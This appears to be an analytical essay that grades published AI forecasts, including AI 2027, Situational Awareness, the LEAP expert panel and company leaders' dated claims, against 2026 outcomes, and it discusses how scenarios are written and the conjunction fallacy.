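In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that the pace was more like 75 per cent. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published the full regrading that August, giving a range of 70 to 90 per cent. Part of the rise may come from changes in what they measured. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the slow SWE-bench result, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025, most of which had been on pace. Dropping the first group would tend to raise the estimate, and dropping the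 second would tend to lower it. Without a regrading of the original list, nobody can say how much of the ten-point rise reflects faster progress. Some of it probably does, because revenue and coding ability both grew quickly in the first half of 2026.

The largest error in the regrading was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, as measured by an opinion survey. The authors suspected that they had picked a poor survey, since people around them seemed to be talking about AI much more. In the comments on the forum version, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader objected that their impressions came from people already interested in AI, and said he trusted the survey more. An author conceded the general point but added that the item should perhaps have been left out, because public awareness does not affect the speed of AI progress. That is a good reason to leave it out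 of a forecast of dates, but not out of a grade for the scenario, which also made claims about the public.

The AI writer who publishes as Second Thoughts (2026) objected that the 65 per cent figure obscured the most important result. Everything in the second half of *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up AI research, and on that measure, called uplift, progress was only 17 per cent of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the low figure mostly reflected a change in their estimate of the starting point. Suppose, with invented numbers, they had predicted that AI would raise research speed from 1.20 to 1.50 times the unaided rate, and now think it rose from 1.00 to 1.25. The rise of 0.25 is 83 per cent of the predicted 0.30. Measured from the old starting point of 1.20, however, the rise is only 0.05, or 17 per cent of the predicted 0.30.

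The reply explains the number, but the authors were still wrong about how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. Nobody can observe that speedup directly. An experiment by the evaluation group METR found that early-2025 tools made experienced programmers slower, while Anthropic's staff estimated in surveys that AI doubled, and later quadrupled, their coding speed. The scenario forecast that AI would make AI research as a whole 1.9 times as fast at the end of 2026, and graders may still disagree about that figure after the date has passed.

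The authors should also have expected a pace below 100 per cent. They set the scenario in 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year, but they thought a later date more likely than not. The scenario has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, whereas Lifland's median forecast was 2030. Steady progress towards his median date would have meant a pace of between 34 and 40 per cent. Actual progress has been about twice as fast as that, though he may have expected a slowdown only in the later stages.

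The authors' forecast dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Revenue kept pace with the scenario, which had the leading company earning $55 billion a year in 2026. Anthropic's securities filing in November reported $17 billion for the third quarter, an annual rate of about $68 billion.

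### Other readers' checks on *AI 2027*

The forecasting company FutureSearch had contributed a more cautious forecast to *AI 2027*, so it had a reason to hope that the scenario would prove too fast. But in the company's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), its forecaster found an "unnerving number of parallels" with events and moved its date for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031. The strongest parallel is in hacking, which OpenBrain's model in *AI 2027* becomes good at as a by-product of learning to code. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious unknown flaws in widely used software, and gave the same explanation. Anthropic then limited access to about 40 organisations, much as OpenBrain keeps a dangerous model to itself.

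Other parallels are looser. In the scenario, the Pentagon quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain, which later sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. In reality, the Pentagon signed a contract with Anthropic, fell out with it over uses of its models that the company refused to allow, and declared the whole company a "supply chain risk". A judge then blocked the order. FutureSearch counted the episode as a match in spirit, and pointed out that OpenAI's easier relations with the Pentagon were closer to the story. A grader with two companies to choose from is more likely to find a match. FutureSearch also admitted that it could not measure how many of a story's details had come true.

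A consultant in Hamburg who maintains an independent tracker followed 53 predictions from *AI 2027* for about a year and sorted them into six groups.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind schedule | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Too early to test | 9 |

For his headline figure, the maintainer counts 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51 per cent, as confirmed, ahead or on track. A strict count of only the 14 confirmed predictions gives 26 per cent, while a generous one that leaves out the emerging and untestable items gives 27 out of 31, or 87 per cent. He noticed that most predictions about capabilities were running late, while those about security and government were arriving early, with Mythos about a year ahead of the matching model in the story. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the view that politics is harder to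 forecast than technology, because the hacking result is a technical one and the match with the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies depends on how loosely one reads the story. The tracker is also not fully independent, because the maintainer uses the authors' own gradings as one of his reference points.

The scenario's clearest political error concerns China. In its section on mid-2026, the Chinese government starts to take AI seriously, merges the country's leading laboratories and pools their computing power. The AI Futures Project conceded in August that this did not seem to have happened, and in December Nardo observed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still competing. The scenario also forecast that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones. That was nearly right, since the project measured a gap of about seven months.

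### *Situational Awareness* and its author's fund

Aschenbrenner argued that AI able to do an AI researcher's job was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He expected the first country to get there to gain a decisive advantage, so he argued that the United States should protect its laboratories' secrets from China. He also expected the government to end up running the work as a national project. His policy proposals depend on these forecasts, which raises the question of whether the forecasts that mattered most to the policy did worse.

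Readers have assessed the essay one and two years after publication. The one-year audit, in June 2025, checked its forecast of growth in computing power. Aschenbrenner had expected the computing power used for training and the efficiency of the algorithms each to grow by half an order of magnitude (about threefold) a year, for a combined tenfold improvement each year. The auditor found this pace "roughly supported", with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend, equivalent to being up to six months early or late.

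Two further gradings came out in 2026, one in March and one at the essay's second anniversary in June. The June scorecard covers eight predictions:

| Prediction | Verdict in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models outdo college graduates at knowledge work by 2025–26 | On track |
| Effective computing power grows about tenfold a year | On track |
| Spending on AI heads towards a trillion dollars | On track, ahead of his projections |
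| Open models fade, and secret methods give America a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AI can do an AI researcher's work by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts its own project by 2027–28 | Open |
| AI research speeds itself up explosively in 2027–29 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

Open models, which anyone can download, did not fade. The grader put the best Chinese ones three to six months behind the leading American systems, at a fraction of the price. A reader objected that the very best models are still proprietary, as Aschenbrenner had said, and that investors are paying enormous sums for that lead. The grader replied that the essay's policy needs more than a short lead, because if a rival can download something nearly as good within months, locking down the laboratories only delays access to the technology. The reply is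 persuasive. The grader also said in advance that he would change his mind if the gap exceeded 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

Aschenbrenner's forecast of $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026 is harder to judge. The March grader called it his clearest miss, because the most generous estimate was then $60 billion. A reader replied that being wrong by less than a factor of two was not bad, particularly with three months left. By June the scorecard listed OpenAI at more than $25 billion and Anthropic at about $20 billion, and it also did not count the forecast as a success. Revenue then grew so quickly that Anthropic's third-quarter rate alone was about $68 billion. The forecast was probably only months early if it referred to the whole industry, but no single company had reached $100 billion by the autumn.

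Both 2026 graders had the language model Claude do much of the research and drafting, so their agreement is not strong evidence. The verdict that AI research by 2027 was still "open" is also out of date. The June grader wrote that no AI had done a research project from start to finish, but AI systems have since proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. Huxiu's *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that each of its engineers now delivers more than 45 times as much code as in 2024.

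Aschenbrenner's supporters judge him by his fund. The blogger Varun, in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026), attributes the fund's success mostly to his having been right about AI before others. Varun quotes the New Yorker's list of his forecasts that came true, including infrastructure spending on the scale of the US defence budget, trouble for traditional software firms, and Chinese spying on AI companies. The list is a favourable selection from a long essay and leaves out his forecast about open models. Readers of the March grading also disagreed about the spying forecast, because successful espionage would leave little public evidence.

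Unlike the other gradings, markets provide a baseline. A share price reflects what other investors expect, so someone who profits from buying data-centre suppliers has usually seen something that they did not. By Varun's figures, the fund gained 439 per cent in the first half of 2026. In July it lost about two-thirds of its value, and AsiaOne's *Gen Z AI star Leopold Aschenbrenner's $57b hedge fund faces meltdown* (2026) reported that it had unwound much of its portfolio. The buyer was the investment firm Citadel, according to Stanciuc's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (2026). The fund lost 65 per cent over the whole third quarter. An investor who put in $100 in January would have had $539 before the crash and about $189 after it, while one who put in $100 just before the crash would have had $35 left.

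The collapse came from borrowing and failed hedges. It does not refute the essay, since AI kept improving in July, but it shows that a forecaster can be right about a technology and still lose heavily on its timing. The earlier gains support only his forecasts about spending and chips, because the fund had no position that depended on a national AI project or on American control of secrets.

Aschenbrenner did not become more cautious after losing money. In a 167-page letter to investors in November, he forecast that AI would advance in 2027 by about as much as in the previous three years. He expects superintelligence in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*), and Huxiu reports that he expects OpenAI, Anthropic and similar companies to earn a combined total of more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. He has a financial interest in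 optimistic forecasts, because his largest private holding is Anthropic and he needs investors to stay. But unlike Kurzweil's readers, his investors can check the revenue forecast within about a year.

### The three forecasts on one scale

The three sets of grades can be compared only roughly, by treating "correct", "confirmed", "ahead" and "on track" as the same grade.

| | *What 2026 looks like* | *AI 2027* | *Situational Awareness* |
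|---|---|---|---|
| Published | August 2021 | April 2025 | June 2024 |
| Kind | Descriptive | Descriptive, disputed on stake | Advocacy |
| Grader | Spicer, early 2025 | Tracker, spring 2026 | Scorecard, June 2026 |
| Right or on track, out of all | 19 of 35 (54%) | 27 of 53 (51%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Right or on track, out of clear verdicts | 19 of 26 (73%) | 27 of 31 (87%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

The bottom row gives no reason to rank the advocate below the others. Aschenbrenner's 75 per cent is based on four verdicts, so changing one would make it 50 or 100. "On track" is also an easier standard to meet than "correct", which favours *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* over the older scenario. In the row above, forecasts that are not yet due lower the scores of those two.

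A forecast's subject affected its accuracy more than its author's purpose did. In all three texts, the forecasts about computing power and AI capabilities were mostly right or somewhat early, while the weakest were about governments, public opinion and the spread of the technology. Both *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* expected China to mobilise for a race. Readers of the March grading could find little sign of this, and one noted that Beijing had been delaying imports of the advanced chips it would want in a race. *AI 2027* is descriptive and *Situational Awareness* is advocacy, so advocacy is a poor explanation for the mistake they share. Their writers also move in the same circles, so the two errors may not be independent.

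Nardo's explanation is that AI forecasters built their reputations by taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously, and that no such graph exists for how voters or presidents will react. She expects forecasting to get worse as politics comes to matter more. Her explanation agrees with Wise's finding that people predict technologies better than their effects. It also suggests why all three texts did well on technology. Extending the trend worked between 2021 and 2026, and most other forecasters expected too little progress, as *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found for the past 18 months. Because all three texts relied on this method, their success is closer to one successful bet than to three. Had progress stalled, the method would have made all of them badly wrong, as it did the energy forecasters of 1972.

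Most of the graders are also authors, contributors or readers who admire the work. That has not produced a gap like the 44 points between Kurzweil's score for himself and the score volunteers gave him. *AI 2027* used the lowest of its averages, and one reader commenting on the February grading said he would have guessed 75 to 80 per cent. But people who thought the scenarios silly have mostly not graded them item by item, so there is no hostile count to compare with the friendly ones.

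The forecasts that made *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* famous cannot be checked yet. The predictions graded so far come from the opening chapters, in which AI keeps improving at about its previous pace. The disputed claim is that progress will accelerate sharply once AI can do the research itself. Second Thoughts observed that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect a long, complicated transition make similar forecasts up to that point. Lifland disagreed with the strongest version of this and expects some evidence earlier, but he and Kokotajlo wrote in February that even at the end of 2026 they probably would not be able to say confidently whether the acceleration would begin in 2027.

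## Forecasts of AI progress by people with and without a stake

While Aschenbrenner's scenario and *AI 2027* were coming out, experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered large surveys about AI, and the heads of AI companies made public predictions. Todd compared these groups in October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were the only group that had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. He thinks that expecting whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have worked pretty well.

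If he is right, the people with the most to gain from predicting fast progress made the most accurate forecast. In March 2025 Todd had argued in *The case for AGI by 2030* that AI might match people at most intellectual work by 2030. On a forum copy of the article, a reader objected that it opened with the views of chief executives. The reader called them "outrageously motivated" to predict an early date and said that nobody trusts tobacco executives on the safety of tobacco.

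Todd also has a stake. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers and steers many of them towards reducing the risks of AI, and it published the 2025 article. He says many people accused him of falling for company hype in that article, so a finding that the companies were nearly right also vindicates him. He was also a member of the main panel he assessed. But he reports his own errors, including some large ones.

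### The panel and the tournament

Most of Todd's figures for the detached groups come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who answer questions every month, alongside about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. On most questions, each person gives a middle estimate, a low one they think has a 25 per cent chance of being too high, and a high one they think has a 25 per cent chance of being too low.

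The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. Industry staff have a financial interest that most of the economists lack, and everyone answered the same questions, so the panel is a better test than Todd's ranking of whether motive affects forecasts. Working in the industry does not seem to have changed people's forecasts much. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the groups were small and rarely statistically significant. In a separate questionnaire published in March 2026, employees of AI companies gave the same median forecast of American economic growth in 2030 as academic economists and the public, 2.5 per cent a year.

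The company leaders gave their forecasts in interviews, posts and letters to governments, not in the panel's questionnaire, and Murphy and colleagues say they cannot compare the two directly. The closest question on the questionnaire described three scenarios for 2030. In the fastest, AI equals or surpasses the best people in most fields. The average expert gave that scenario 23 per cent, the average superforecaster 14 and the average member of the public 26, so on this question the public expected faster progress than the experts. Murphy and colleagues report the 23 per cent as the chance of rapid progress, but the question asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030. A panellist who was certain of moderate progress but expected a fifth of the others to call it rapid should have answered 20 per cent.

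The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, provides older evidence. Superforecasters and specialists forecast long-term risks from AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. On the 38 questions settled by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both underestimated AI, however. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI did so in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, both groups also underestimated AI's scores on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. These results support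 Todd's ranking of experts above superforecasters on AI.

### A mathematics test

FrontierMath, compiled by the research group Epoch AI, is a set of several hundred original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. In mid-2025 the LEAP panel forecast the best score an AI system would achieve on the three easier tiers by the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. The panel was not asked about the end of 2026, so the table uses the midpoint between the 2025 and 2027 forecasts.

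| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 31% | 43% (midpoint) | 55% | 75% |
| Median member of the public | 27% | 33% (midpoint) | 38% | 50% |
| Actual best score | 40% | 94% by September | | |

The experts were about 50 points too low for 2026. Their ranges were also too narrow. The median expert gave only a 25 per cent chance to a score above 93 per cent by the end of 2030, and an AI system passed that level more than four years before then. The superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts', so Todd's ranking of the two groups does not hold on this question.

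Todd writes that he forecast 32 per cent for the end of 2026 and 97 per cent for 2030, and that he was more bullish than most. A forecast of 32 per cent for 2026 can't have been more bullish than most, because it is well below the experts' midpoint. He probably gave that figure for the end of 2025, when it would have been one point above the median.

Part of the jump came from a change in the test. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June 2026, after which all scores rose. The errors had apparently caused correct answers to be marked wrong. The panel was forecasting scores on the uncorrected test, but the correction is unlikely to explain a 50-point gap.

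Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, almost exactly the actual 2025 score of 40.7, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Most worked or studied in AI, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that AI surpassing people at every task would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. This largely worried group therefore did better than the more neutral LEAP panel, despite forecasting several months earlier. However, the survey organisers had told them that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 24 per cent, whereas the LEAP panel started from Epoch AI's own measurement of 19 per cent.

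The 421 forecasters were less accurate about the world outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did. That overestimate matches their own concerns, which is consistent with people overrating what they pay attention to. But those who expected AI to surpass people by 2030 forecast the tests no more accurately than those who expected it later.

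A simple rule would have come closer than the LEAP panel on FrontierMath in 2026. Scores on such tests tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so it makes sense to extend the odds, meaning the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved, instead of the score. The best score rose from about 1 per cent in June 2024 to 29 per cent in August 2025, which multiplied the odds by 39 in 14 months:

Odds in September 2026 = 0.41 × 39^(13/14) ≈ 12.3

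Score = 12.3 / (1 + 12.3) ≈ 92 per cent

This baseline has the advantage of hindsight and uses a score from August 2025 that most of the panel had not seen. It would still have given 54 per cent for the end of 2025, which is further from the actual result than the LEAP experts' median. Todd admits that he made a similar mistake by not fully appreciating that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20.

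Most forecasters have since become more bullish. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found in the spring that both LEAP groups expected AI to have a greater impact than they had nine months earlier. Even people who already expected fast progress have sometimes underestimated it. Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that one of her January forecasts of the length of software task AI could manage already looked clearly too cautious by early March.

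### Unsolved problems in mathematics

In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a long-standing unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered prizes since 2000. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to a second, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. This came 21 months after the survey, compared with the 29 years implied by the median estimate. By October, according to Todd, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August.

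The LEAP panel had more information and was less wrong. In August and September 2025 the median expert gave AI a 10 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Todd put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent, a forecast he calls "woefully off".

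The scores for these forecasts depend on whether the graders accept the September 2026 proof now or wait for the prize to be awarded. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, so the award cannot come before late 2028. Many panellists gave this rule as a reason for their low probabilities. A 10 per cent forecast for 2027 has a very poor Brier score of 0.81 if the graders accept the proof now, but an excellent 0.01 if they wait. Some panellists with low numbers may therefore have been forecasting the prize committee's timetable more than the ability of AI.

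Two public statements from 2025 show that a forecaster with a stake can be more accurate than one without. In January Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. In June the president of the Clay Institute said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of them. A rival company produced the solution about two months after the end of Hassabis's range. LEAP panellists with high forecasts often cited Hassabis's statement, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed claims from companies. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, also foresaw the progress in July 2025, in a forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

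### Company leaders' dated claims

Other claims by company leaders did badly. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks both as missed, along with a forecast by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. It had settled five forecasts by August 2026, and only one was a hit.

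That 20 per cent hit rate is a poor guide to the leaders' accuracy. The ledger contains the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. One of the four misses came from the scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Altman had written only that the first agents "may" join the workforce, and Luu would have left such a claim out of his audit. The scoring of the one hit is also generous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a campaigner against building superhuman AI, is credited with predicting the Olympiad gold medal, although he put the chance at only 16 per cent or a little more when he made the bet.

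*2025 in AI predictions*, which grades forecasts about that year, also includes some by sceptics and outsiders. Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would manage more than four of a list of hard tasks by the end of 2025. The AI researcher Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and none did.

### When a late arrival counts as a miss

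In a securities filing of October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. That was 18 months after Amodei's forecast, at the end of the range that Todd's rule would allow. The filing doesn't give the month in which Claude first passed 90 per cent, so the true delay may be shorter. It also covers only one company, which builds a coding model. About a year after the forecast, GitHub's data showed that around 46 per cent of code was AI-assisted, even in files where programmers had the tool switched on. If Amodei meant code in general, his forecast was further off than the filing suggests.

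The State of AI Report, an annual review from the investment firm Air Street Capital, grades its own one-year forecasts strictly, even though the firm invests in AI companies and so has a reason to be lenient. It claims 33 full hits out of 69. It counts its 2018 forecast that access to Asian chip firms would become part of the trade war between the United States and China as a miss, although chips were at the centre of the dispute by 2022. The report argues that a prediction only counts as a forecast if it can turn out wrong by a set date.

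The strict rule treats a forecast that is a few months late the same as one that is off by decades. Dividing the time a forecaster allowed by the time the event took preserves this difference and treats fast and slow forecasters alike.

| Forecast | Time allowed | Time taken | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers' median: a Millennium-type problem | 29 years | 21 months | About 17 times too long |
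| LEAP's median expert: 75% on FrontierMath | 5½ years | 14 months at most | Over 4 times too long |
| Hassabis: a Millennium Prize problem | 12 to 18 months | 20 months, by a rival | 1.1 to 1.7 times too short |
| Amodei: 90% of code | 3 to 6 months | 18 months at most, at Anthropic | Up to 3 to 6 times too short |
| Musk: AI smarter than any person | 12 months | Not yet, after 24 | At least 2 times too short |

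On this measure Hassabis was by far the most accurate, and Amodei was about as far off as the LEAP experts, but in the opposite direction. Todd's statement that the leaders were only a little too optimistic fits Hassabis better than Amodei or Musk. The table is a small selection, and the two forecasts in it that were too slow both concern mathematics, where almost nobody foresaw how fast AI would improve.

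Todd's rule also allows a wide range of dates for longer forecasts. Multiplying a wait by up to three adds at most a year to a six-month promise, but much more to a longer one. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical, and noted that Anthropic seemed to be the only AI company with an official date. If "late 2026" means December, the forecast was for 21 months ahead, and tripling that gives June 2030. By then, many of the LEAP experts who thought the leaders' timelines far too short could also claim to have been right.

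### Why the leaders might have come close

Company leaders see models months before anyone else, and Hassabis presumably had inside knowledge when he said his team was close. Such knowledge should help most with short forecasts about a company's own product, but Amodei's forecast about code was one of the leaders' worst, and Musk's one-year forecast was no better. The industry group on the LEAP panel also shows no sign of an advantage, since it forecast much like everyone else, though few of its members may have seen unreleased models.

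People outside the companies can also know a subject well. Superforecasters were the most bullish group on when AI would forecast as well as they do, though they had a professional reason to expect a later date. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, their median was 2028, and many explained that the test favoured AI because it used a fixed human score from 2024. Even that median was too late, as AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

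Leaders can also help their forecasts come true, much as Intel helped Moore's. Anthropic decides which tools its engineers use, and it can direct money and computing power at whatever Amodei, its chief executive, has promised. This explains the 90 per cent figure at Anthropic better than it explains the Navier–Stokes proof, because a company can require its staff to use Claude but can't ensure that a proof is found. Leaders also have little such influence over the wider economy. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effects on employment by now, and there have been none.

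The simplest explanation, which also applies to the three AI scenarios, is that progress was fast, so whoever forecast the fastest progress did well. If AI had stalled in 2025, the public's forecasts would have been the closest and Todd's ranking would have been nearly reversed. The same confidence can fail in another period, as it did in Hinton's forecast about radiologists. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17 per cent between 2014 and 2023.

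Forecasts of fast progress have not been more accurate on every measure. An analysis for Open Philanthropy of an earlier forecasting tournament found that participants had underestimated progress on AI tests but overestimated the growth of computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Progress has run at about 75 per cent of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, one of the fastest recent forecasts. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests also exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compared test-based estimates of the length of task that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time with internal data from two companies. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Most of the evidence that forecasters without a stake underestimated progress comes from tests and mathematics, whereas several of the leaders'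 boldest claims were about work. The typical LEAP forecast was that people would do 4 per cent of working tasks with AI at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 per cent.

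## How AI scenarios are written, and which past errors the methods address

A forecaster can extend a trend in test scores, but a scenario must also cover governments, rival companies and public opinion. *AI 2027* is useful for studying how authors fill in those parts, because Kokotajlo and colleagues describe their procedure on its front page.

### How the team wrote *AI 2027*

AI 2027 was written one period at a time. The first period was based on trends and ran up to mid-2025. Each later period was written as if the earlier ones had happened, until the story reached an ending. The draft was then scrapped and the process started again, which is a sensible precaution because writing a late chapter can expose a mistake in an early one.

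According to AI 2027, its first ending was not chosen in advance, whereas Lovins set a goal for his soft path and worked backward from it. In that ending, the companies keep racing and AI kills everyone. The second, "slowdown" ending starts from roughly the same premises and was written to show a more hopeful outcome. Because its direction was chosen in advance, it deserves less weight as a forecast.

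The team ran about 25 war games for the parts of the scenario that depend on how people react to one another. In the version described on the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, eight to 14 people play for four hours. The game opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. Most games end with superintelligence. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a world war. Because each player pursues the interests of an assigned role, the games should expose stories that depend on a government or company failing to react.

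The team starts the games in April 2027 because it considers its scenario close to a robust prediction only up to that point. That date has not arrived, so nobody can tell yet whether the games improved the forecast. Every game begins with a superhuman coder, so the games cannot test whether one will exist by April 2027.

More than 100 people commented on drafts, including the sceptic Gary Marcus, and FutureSearch supplied separate forecasts. Many of the commenters work on AI safety, so they may share the authors' blind spots. The project therefore also offered critics $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

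### A plan written as a story

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*. Four of its six authors had also written *AI 2027*. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, and they delay it until 2040. Companies publish all their AI research, and each country places its data centres where the other can destroy them in response to cheating. In the launch post, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". They do not expect governments to adopt it, but they do use the scenario to predict the effects if governments did. If nobody adopts the plan, nobody can grade those predictions. Lovins's conditional forecast of renewable energy raised the same difficulty.

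AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains why the team wanted a detailed story. An abstract proposal can hide gaps that a story exposes, because the writer has to keep working out what happens next. In one draft, the two countries agreed to a pause before either had built a superhuman coder. The team then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance would not exist in time, so it added a crash programme to develop it. The team acknowledges that a plan can pass this test and still be bad. It compares the story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which helps the client reject unsound designs but is not enough to win the contract. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander adds that the plan can serve as a minimum standard, so that people can ask whether a politician's proposal leads anywhere as good.

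The most detailed criticism was Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026). Plan A pauses progress in AI software from about 2030, but computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase would make AI's acceleration of its own development about five times as fast. Four such increases would make it about 600 times as fast (5⁴), so if the deal collapsed in 2040, a year of runaway progress could take less than a day. Davidson also doubts that either government would carry out its threat to destroy the other's data centres, factories and robots, because that would wreck most of the physical economy.

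A reader objected that some research steps take time no matter how many chips are available. The multiplier is also very uncertain. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow the acceleration sixfold, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8. Compounded over four tenfold cuts, that range becomes 150 to about 4,100. Larsen suggests that someone write a version of the plan that limits chips instead of software.

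Other critics questioned the politics and the economics, where AI forecasters have been weakest. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes one who could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country. A reader of the launch post thought the authors had neglected an obvious option, a government takeover of the AI companies. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, found the economic argument weak even for someone who accepts the technological one.

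### The conjunction problem

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote that his first reaction to Plan A was that too many unlikely things had to go right. He later decided it was a good plan for a hard problem. His first reaction points to a problem with all detailed scenarios. Each added event makes a story more vivid but cannot make it more probable, because two events are never more likely to happen together than either is alone.

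People often judge a specific description to be more likely than a general one that includes it. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a fictional woman named Linda to 142 students. She was outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second answer cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, but 85 per cent of the students chose it.

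Professional analysts made the same mistake. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of analysts how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

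Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11 per cent

If a scenario has ten steps, and each is 95 per cent likely given the steps before it, the whole scenario is only about 60 per cent likely. Readers who find every step plausible may not notice how much less likely the whole scenario is.

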